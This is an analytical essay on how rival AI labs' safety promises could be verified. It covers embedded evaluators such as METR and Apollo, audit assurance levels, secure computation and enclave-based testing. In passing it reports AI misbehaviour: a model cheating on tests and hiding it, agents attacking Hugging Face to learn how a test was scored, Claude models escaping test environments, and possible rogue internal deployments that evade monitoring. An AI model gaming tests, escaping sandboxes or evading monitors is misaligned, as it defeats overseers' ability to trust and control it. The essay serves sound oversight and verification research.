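SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. A lab could do so just before it cheated. The labs could guard against this by letting evaluators announce that they had lost access and by agreeing beforehand to treat the loss as a breach.

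### What could follow a finding

For a small lapse, such as finishing tests three days late, the verifier could tell the lab privately and give it a deadline to fix the problem. Rivals would not know about the lapse in the meantime, so this would add to their detection lag. For a serious breach, such as starting a forbidden training run, a private warning and a month to respond would help the lab that broke its promise.

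A verifier can end the lag by publishing its findings, if it is free to do so. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Under those terms, rivals couldn't be sure that a report showing no problems was complete. Anthropic has said that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic.

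A published breach could also release the other labs from their own promises. In a cartel this would bring back competition, which is good for customers, but among AI labs it could restart the race that the agreement was meant to slow, possibly over a misread log. A milder rule would let the other labs train for as long as the offender had, much as cartel members evened out their tonnages.

Anthropic's policy already makes some of the company's restraint depend on what rivals do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced it. Anthropic argued that if one careful lab paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace.

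Under Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
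- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it could still choose to pause. The four revisions between April and July kept both promises but twice changed the definition of the threshold that triggers them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans a separate policy on the pace of development.

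Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Comparable assurance about every competitor could supply the evidence the second promise requires, and one bad report could suspend that promise. Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches dismissed as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would never slow down.

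A regulator could use penalties to make cheating less profitable, which private notice and publication may fail to do. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes no such penalties. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, President Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

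In the running example, a lab that still earns 10 a month after discovery because of its secret lead has lost nothing by cheating. A penalty of 4 a month, through fines or a ban on selling the model, would bring *p* back down to 6 and make a nine-month lag tolerable again. That penalty is 40 per cent of what the lab earned by complying, and it would have to last as long as the lead.

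## What have outside evaluators been able to see and compare at AI labs so far?

Until recently, most outside evaluators saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. They tested it with questions and tasks and reported on its abilities. Such tests can't reveal a secret training run or how a lab uses its models internally, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks also depend on the monitoring and procedures around a model.

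### Tests of finished models

Governments came closest to testing rival labs' models in the same way. In late 2024, what is now the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. Both times they assessed the model's abilities in biology, cyber attacks and software development, and compared it with models already on the market. The companies took part voluntarily.

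In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs and both institutes as outside testers. They received early versions of its o3 model and the candidates for launch. OpenAI said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in system cards, the documents that labs publish with new models, so the lab decided what its account of the tests included.

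OpenAI describes this kind of work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular risk. A team with that freedom may find problems the lab hadn't thought of. But two teams may test for the same danger in different ways, and then nobody can compare their results.

OpenAI gave METR remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating led to three different scores, and to its unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved and concealed it. METR found this disclosure reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse behaviour too. But if a later model seemed better behaved, it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release tests can't show whether this has happened, because that would require deep access to the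 lab's internal systems.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models without a third party. Each ran its own alignment tests with some safeguards relaxed and published its results that August. Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for made-up facts, which limited both their errors and their usefulness.

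Each lab compared the other's models with its own, so readers got two comparisons, both made by competitors. Neither lab inspected the other's records, so in that respect they saw less than the paper company AWA, whose employee went to Sarrió's premises to check Sarrió's sales.

Evaluators can test some models without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that involved no contact with either company. Anyone can download those models, but outsiders need permission to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

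### One process at four companies

In its progress report for November 2025, METR (2025) planned a broader exercise that would assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public judgement about the industry. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

METR designed the process with help from staff at the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

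METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not make such a deployment highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company did. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned these changes only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions.

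All four companies had gone through the same process, but METR "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons" between them. The public report was a little like the totals that the copper-tube producers received from 1998 on, because a lab could learn something from it about the group but not which rival had the weakest monitoring. METR had seen all four companies and could compare them much better than any of them could.

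### Longer investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR then began investigating incidents at Anthropic, where Claude models had escaped from test environments and entered outside organisations' systems.

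These investigations could eventually allow a useful comparison, because one evaluator is studying similar failures at two rival labs. METR proposes to read transcripts, interview employees and examine the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. But an investigation starts only after somebody has noticed an incident, so it is a poor way to find out whether a lab is hiding something.

METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had invited METR. The evaluators interviewed about 15 people and saw test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

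A week after finishing, METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

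Employees had given much higher estimates in informal polls, where they said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, and because a researcher who works faster on one task doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The conclusion was awkward for Anthropic, because Amodei had called for a slower pace while METR was still collecting its evidence. The company let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

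Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as a trade-off. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the exact causes could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious problem for an arrangement meant to reassure rivals, because Anthropic wanted to keep the evidence from them.

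The result also covered only one company. If OpenAI had promised to slow down on the condition that Anthropic did too, it would now have some reason to think that Anthropic was speeding up, but Anthropic would have no equivalent estimate for OpenAI. Lorica reports that even the figure for Anthropic falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other labs' models.

During the same visit, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider can therefore usefully challenge a lab's judgement about its own thresholds. But METR's opinion appeared on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after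 the date it concerned. That is longer than the three months rivals had to detect a breach in the earlier invented example, where a cheat's lead grew every month.

Smaller engagements can find faults more quickly. In a three-week exercise reported in March, a METR employee attacked some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise, which probably improved Anthropic's security but did not show whether OpenAI's monitors had similar vulnerabilities.

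### What each assurance level would require

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues wanted to help readers tell a quick test from a deep investigation. They define frontier AI auditing as a third party rigorously checking developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information.

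The paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. Each level includes the access of the one before and adds more. The paper calls the cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system through remote access, its reasoning and limited internal information | Undisclosed systems or training runs, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
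| AAL-2 | Months at least | Samples of logs, records of computing power, safety documents, past incidents and staff from several departments | Secret training runs and sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The inner workings of all models, detailed computing accounts, relevant internal messages and any area of concern | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
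| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, training data, hardware and facilities, with inspections at short notice | New methods of evasion or compromised chip suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

The paper emphasizes the risk of what it calls abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about what it examined but wrong about the company. An auditor might find a public chatbot safe without examining an internal research model that has wider permissions. Or it might approve a system on Monday and not know that the company relaxed a filter on Tuesday. The paper therefore recommends auditing whole companies and monitoring the parts that change quickly.

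Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and AAL-2 by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

This makes a promise not to start a training run hard to verify. An AAL-2 auditor can inspect records of computing power but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is the lowest level at which the paper's example of a conclusion confirms that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed limit. The chip-hour subtraction described earlier is easy, but getting logs that a dishonest lab couldn't have altered is much harder. The paper says that at the lower levels auditors will probably have to take claims about computing power on trust.

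METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1, since it relied mostly on remote access and information from OpenAI. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were closer to AAL-2 because METR saw computing data and interviewed staff. But it was measuring how fast Anthropic was improving its models, so the work wasn't a general audit of whether the company kept its promises.

### What became of the September pledges

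Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. By December both companies had arrangements with outsiders, but the terms were very different.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture is also a business partner, which raises a question about its independence. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff could talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

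Anthropic has a three-tier system for outside evaluators. Only METR had reached the top tier, which lets it publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can publicly say whether it thinks they were justified. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without permission but see less. In the bottom tier, the biosecurity group SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before publishing.

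In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal may tell evaluators less.

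On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares two of these pilots with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
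| Access | Similar to an employee's, with set exceptions | Agreed models, records and periods, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Length | Started by 15 October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Publication | No company veto, but redactions in agreed categories | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

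Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine training, tests and internal use at OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

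Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but rival labs won't. The six-week pilot begins in December, so no findings will probably be available before 2027.

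METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Both projects are useful, but neither is a general check on whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

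Several researchers said OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

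The critics seem right about the pledge. The table shows a large difference in access, although Anthropic's arrangement also has exceptions and is too recent to have much of a record. Anyone comparing the two companies would be setting a broad assessment of Anthropic against several narrow ones of OpenAI.

### How much a clean report tells a rival

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that each of two rivals is breaking a promise. One rival's evaluator would catch 80 per cent of such breaches, and the other's would catch 20 per cent. Neither evaluator raises false alarms, and both publish clean reports.

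For the first rival, the chance of an undetected breach is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, and the chance that it is honest is 80 per cent, so the probability of cheating after the clean report is 4/84, or about 5 per cent. For the second rival it is 16/96, or about 17 per cent, only slightly below the 20 per cent before the evaluation.

A lab reading these reports would need to know how much each evaluator could have caught. So far it has some clues, such as the length of the visit and the number of models tested, but no detection rates. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did this, labs could at least see when two clean reports came from very different checks.

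The evaluators would also need to test the same claims at each lab. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's own safety claims and report publicly. A lab could then pass more easily by claiming less. Suppose one lab claims its monitors catch 99 per cent of attempts to sabotage its code, while a rival claims only that it has monitors. The first lab could fail an honest audit while the second passed, even if the first had much better monitoring. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing on the claims before the audits begin.

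Outside evaluators have therefore produced a good deal of assurance, but very little of it can be compared across labs. The government tests compared models, and METR's pilot put four companies through one process, but neither showed which labs had kept a promise about training or internal use. The embedded evaluators may come closer to showing this, especially METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. To compare the two labs properly, METR would need similar access at both and permission to publish the comparison.

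### When rivals share an evaluator

Using one evaluator for every lab seems likely to make results comparable, but a problem with that evaluator could affect several labs at once. Pattern Labs, the security firm that tested o3 for OpenAI and later renamed itself Irregular, was involved as a contractor in test incidents at both Meta and Google in 2026. Its involvement doesn't by itself show that it was at fault in either case.

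Suppose each evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of setting up a test badly. If two labs use separate evaluators that make independent mistakes, the chance that both tests are bad is 1 per cent. If they share an evaluator that makes the same mistake at both labs, the chance is 10 per cent.

Sharing an evaluator may still produce a better comparison. With separate evaluators, there is an 18 per cent chance that exactly one test is bad, in which case one lab may look safer only because of the error. A shared mistake might affect both labs about equally and leave their ranking unchanged. But if the labs have agreed not to release a model above a fixed level of capability, a test that underestimates both models could lead to both being released even though they exceed the limit.

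A common evaluator also learns several companies' secrets. Brundage and colleagues warn that information could spill over from one client to another. A security breach at the evaluator could expose all its clients at once. If they all stopped using it during the investigation, they would lose their outside check at the same time.

The labs could share a test without relying on a single evaluator. Two teams could run the same test on each lab's model with the same instructions, and a large difference between their results would suggest that one team had made a mistake. AAL-4 requires several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies. That would cost more, and a flaw in the common test could still mislead everyone.

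### The White House accord and the audit laws

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Companies can choose either, but an evaluator might test one model for a few weeks while an auditor might check a whole company's conduct. Each company also largely decides which outsider to use and how much access to give.

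Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's new access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its four agreements supported its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds this plausible but says the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge. If both judgements are right, a company can satisfy the accord without giving anyone employee-level access, and rivals can't infer much from its signature.

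Legislation could make outside checks depend less on a company's goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 includes audit requirements for AI developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. A registry would help a lab find out who had checked its rival, but it wouldn't show how thorough the check was. Mandatory audits would also need a common standard, because if auditors measured each developer against its own safety plan, two developers could both pass with very different levels of caution.

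The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also bring in independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate such models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so it could give several rivals the same test whether or not they had signed.

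## Can a lab's claim be verified without exposing its secrets?

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have so far protected the labs' secrets with contracts, limits on access and redactions. These methods leave a lab with two worries. The verifier may learn too much and then talk, change jobs or have its files stolen. Rivals may also learn too much from the verifier's report, even if every evaluator is discreet. Anthropic had this second worry when it redacted METR's evidence about what was speeding up Anthropic's research.

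| Secret | Why a verifier might need it | What a careless report could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | To test a model more deeply than by asking it questions | Very little, unless the test copies weights into its results |
| Training methods | To tell whether a job counts as forbidden training | Which technique made the lab's models improve faster |
| Training data | To look for forbidden material, such as certain biological sequences | Where the lab gets its best data |
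| Unreleased capabilities | To compare a model with an agreed limit | That a capability is within reach and a product may be coming |
| Security weaknesses | To check that the controls work | Where to break in |

The verifier also has secrets to protect. Harack points out that a test of whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon may itself contain that information. Test questions also lose their value if they get into a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of the 31 models examined.

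### Adding up three secrets

A secret is safest when its owner never hands it over. In a hypothetical example, three labs want to know the total number of chip-hours they used for training, but none wants to reveal its own figure. Lab A used 120 million, Lab B used 80 million and Lab C used 50 million.

A picks a secret number, 700, adds it to its own figure of 120, and passes 820 to B. B adds its 80 and passes 900 to C. C adds its 50 and returns 950 to A, which subtracts 700 and announces the total, 250. The graphite producers could have done the same with their shared calculator.

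B sees 820 but doesn't know whether that is 700 plus 120 or 600 plus 220. To hide its figure completely, A should draw its secret number at random from 0 to 999, and everyone should drop the thousands, so that 1,130 becomes 130. Without that rule, if B received 15, it would know that A had used no more than 15.

Each lab can also learn something about the others from the total. A knows that it used 120, so it can work out that B and C used 130 between them. If there were only two labs, each could work out exactly what the other had used.

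A lab's two neighbours can also get around the mask by combining what they know. A knows it sent 820 to B, and C knows it received 900 from B, so together they can tell that B added 80. With three labs, they learn nothing new this way, because they could already subtract their own figures from the total. But suppose a fourth lab, D, sits between C and A and used 60. From the total of 310, A and C could work out only that B and D used 140 between them, but by combining the numbers they sent and received, they can still find B's 80.

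The mask doesn't stop a lab from giving a false figure. If B adds 30 instead of 80, the three labs get a total of 200 and nobody can tell it is wrong. A can also lie at the end, because only A knows the secret number. To catch either lie, somebody has to compare the figures with the labs' records.

### Letting an inspector read but not copy

To have a claim verified, the lab can let a few people in to read the records on its own premises and computers. The lab checks their notes for agreed kinds of secrets before the notes leave the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

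Inspectors can follow up an odd answer or ask for a file that nobody had planned to show them. But a rival lab learns only that the inspectors saw some records and found them convincing. It has to trust that the inspectors are competent and honest, and that the inspected lab showed them genuine and complete files. The inspected lab has to trust the inspectors to keep its secrets. Harack observes that programmers can write code that keeps only what the job requires, while a human inspector remembers what he has seen. AC-Treuhand collected its coloured papers at the end of each meeting, but participants still went home with handwritten notes.

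METR used this approach during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, though for a wider purpose. The AAL-2 estimate of $1 million or more gives a rough idea of the cost. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for the auditors to read. The auditors would have to trust the summary, so the lab's own model would be a poor choice to write it.

### How much a pass or a fail gives away

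The verifier still has to tell the other labs something, but a useful report can be as short as one word. The labs agree on a test and a pass mark, and the verifier runs the test and announces only "pass" or "fail".

A one-word result also makes it safer for a lab to run tests that it hasn't seen. A test could be designed to leak secrets through its results, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a pass or fail leaves very little room for this. It carries one bit of information, while the weights of even a small model, with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, take up 32 billion bits. The program that runs the test can also allow it to query the model but not to read individual weights.

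A series of yes-or-no answers can still reveal a figure that a lab wants to keep secret. If a verifier may ask whether the lab used more than any number of chip-hours it chooses, it can halve the range of possible figures with each question. Ten answers can narrow a range of 0 to 1,024 million chip-hours to a range of 1 million. The labs should therefore set in advance which questions the verifier may ask and how often.

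Rivals can also infer one lab's figures by comparing reports. If three labs used 250 million chip-hours in total last month and four used 310 million this month, the newcomer probably used about 60 million. Even a pass-or-fail result can reveal the whole secret. If a lab fails a test meant to show that its models can't automate its own research, its rivals learn that a model with this ability exists, which may encourage them to build one.

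Such a short report also omits information that rivals legitimately need, including whether a lab passed easily or barely and how uncertain the result was. Under the 24-hour limit imagined earlier, a verifier might have passed GPT-5.6 Sol without anyone outside knowing how doubtful that result was. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version and sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A regulator could then judge a doubtful pass, but a rival would still see only the short version.

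A bare "pass" also requires the other parties to trust whoever announces it. Cryptographers have developed several ways to reduce the trust required.

### Calculating with hidden numbers

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from inputs they never show one another. In its simplest form, each lab splits its figure into random pieces, keeps one, and gives one to each of the other labs. The table repeats the earlier sum using this method, with everyone again dropping the thousands.

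| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Total of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 120 | 400 | 350 | 370 | 1,120 |
| B's figure, 80 | 610 | 250 | 220 | 1,080 |
| C's figure, 50 | 90 | 700 | 260 | 1,050 |
| What each lab announces | 100 | 300 | 850 | 1,250 |

Each lab adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The three announcements add up to 1,250, or 250 after dropping the thousands. If D joined with its 60, A and C could no longer work out B's figure by pooling what they know. They would learn only that B and D had used 140 between them, which they could already get by subtracting their own figures from the total.

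In principle, a lab and a verifier could test a model this way, with both the weights and the questions split into pieces. But while the parties can add hidden numbers without communicating, they have to exchange messages to multiply two of them. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token it produces, so the traffic would be enormous.

The method shows that a result follows from the inputs. Each party has to trust its own software and assume that the others aren't all conspiring against it. Stronger versions also detect a party that departs from the procedure. No version checks whether the inputs are true, so B's false 30 would still produce a total of 200.

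Trask and colleagues illustrate a shortcut with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Both could send their balances to a sealed computer that runs a program they have inspected, names the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. The pilots at AI labs have used this method.

### A sealed computer that can identify its software

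The sealed computer is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It is a protected part of an ordinary computer, whose chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. An AI test in an enclave goes like this:

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it burns in secret numbers from which the chip derives a signing key. It also publishes a certificate, so that anyone can recognise the chip's signature.
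2. As the enclave starts, the chip takes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The lab and the verifier each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same program, they can work out the right hashes for themselves.
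4. Only if the hashes match does the lab send in its encrypted model and the verifier its encrypted questions.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave signs a single statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone who finds this statement in a public log can confirm which test ran on which model and what the result was, without seeing the weights or the questions.

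A lab may also want to hide some of the model's code, but a verifier that can't read it can't be sure that the code won't copy the test questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues would let the lab black out passages if the software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

### What the pilots tested

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, ran a first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. It used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the government's test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files, run the test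 and return the results. The participants spent the rest of the time writing and approving the computation.

Two years later, Google DeepMind put a real secret at stake by letting outsiders test one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the test in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names two testers, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. AVERI used questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. The questions covered dangers such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. The Singapore institute used its own private questions about harmful content in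 a local context.

Isaac and colleagues write that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google could not see the questions. The claim about the questions depends on trusting Google more than the method is supposed to require. An enclave protects its users as long as the chip's manufacturer and the company that runs the computer don't conspire. In this pilot, Google ran the computer, owned the model under test and provided the service that signed and checked the attestation. Google also kept some of the model's code hidden, because running the model on public code alone would have taken too much engineering, and the hidden code did not go through the approved-list check. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly from its source.

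Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google, AVERI and OpenMined, disclose all these weaknesses. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the setup. The pilot offered reasonable protection against test questions accidentally ending up in Google's training data. But a rival that suspected Google of cheating would want somebody else to run the computer and check the attestation.

The pilot showed that the procedure works, but the technical report gives no test scores, so the public learned nothing from it about the model's safety. The test fitted on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors for its weights alone, and the enclaves would have to encrypt everything that passed between the processors. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between many processors could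 reveal something about a model's design.

NIST, the American standards institute, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's secrets and the data owner's.

### What an enclave costs and where it can fail

Schnabl and colleagues measured the computing overhead for Llama-3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their enclave could use only ordinary processors, which are slow for this kind of work, so they also ran the model without an enclave on an ordinary processor and on a graphics processor.

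| | Ordinary processor, in an enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers in a multiple-choice exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics processor. The enclave costs about 48 times as much, but most of that comes from the slower hardware. On the same kind of processor, the enclave raises the cost by a factor of 2.2. (The paper's text gives 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor, which matches the ordinary processor without an enclave.)

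Newer graphics processors have enclaves of their own, which Schnabl and colleagues expect could reduce the computing overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues put the overhead much lower, at under 5 per cent, but they take that figure from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and not from their own pilot.

To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues compressed its weights to 4 bits each, and the compressed copy scored worse on the exam. An enclave can certify that a lab made the compressed copy from the full model, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. A lab that promised to stay below a capability limit could pass with the compressed copy even if the original exceeds the limit.

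Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current ones. Harack thinks they are probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. Running the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers would make the result more believable, because a cheat would have to corrupt them all. But Schnabl and colleagues note that this would put the secrets at greater risk, since a thief would need to break only one.

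### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A lab could use one to show that a particular answer came from a particular model, and it wouldn't need a special chip.

The lab begins with a cryptographic commitment, a hash, or digital fingerprint, that fixes the weights without revealing them. It includes a long random number in the hash so that nobody can guess a short secret by hashing every possibility. The verifier then sends a question, and the lab runs the model, records every step of the arithmetic, and turns the record into a polynomial, a formula like *x*³ + 2*x* + 5 but far longer. If the lab cheated in any step, its polynomial differs from the one correct arithmetic would produce.

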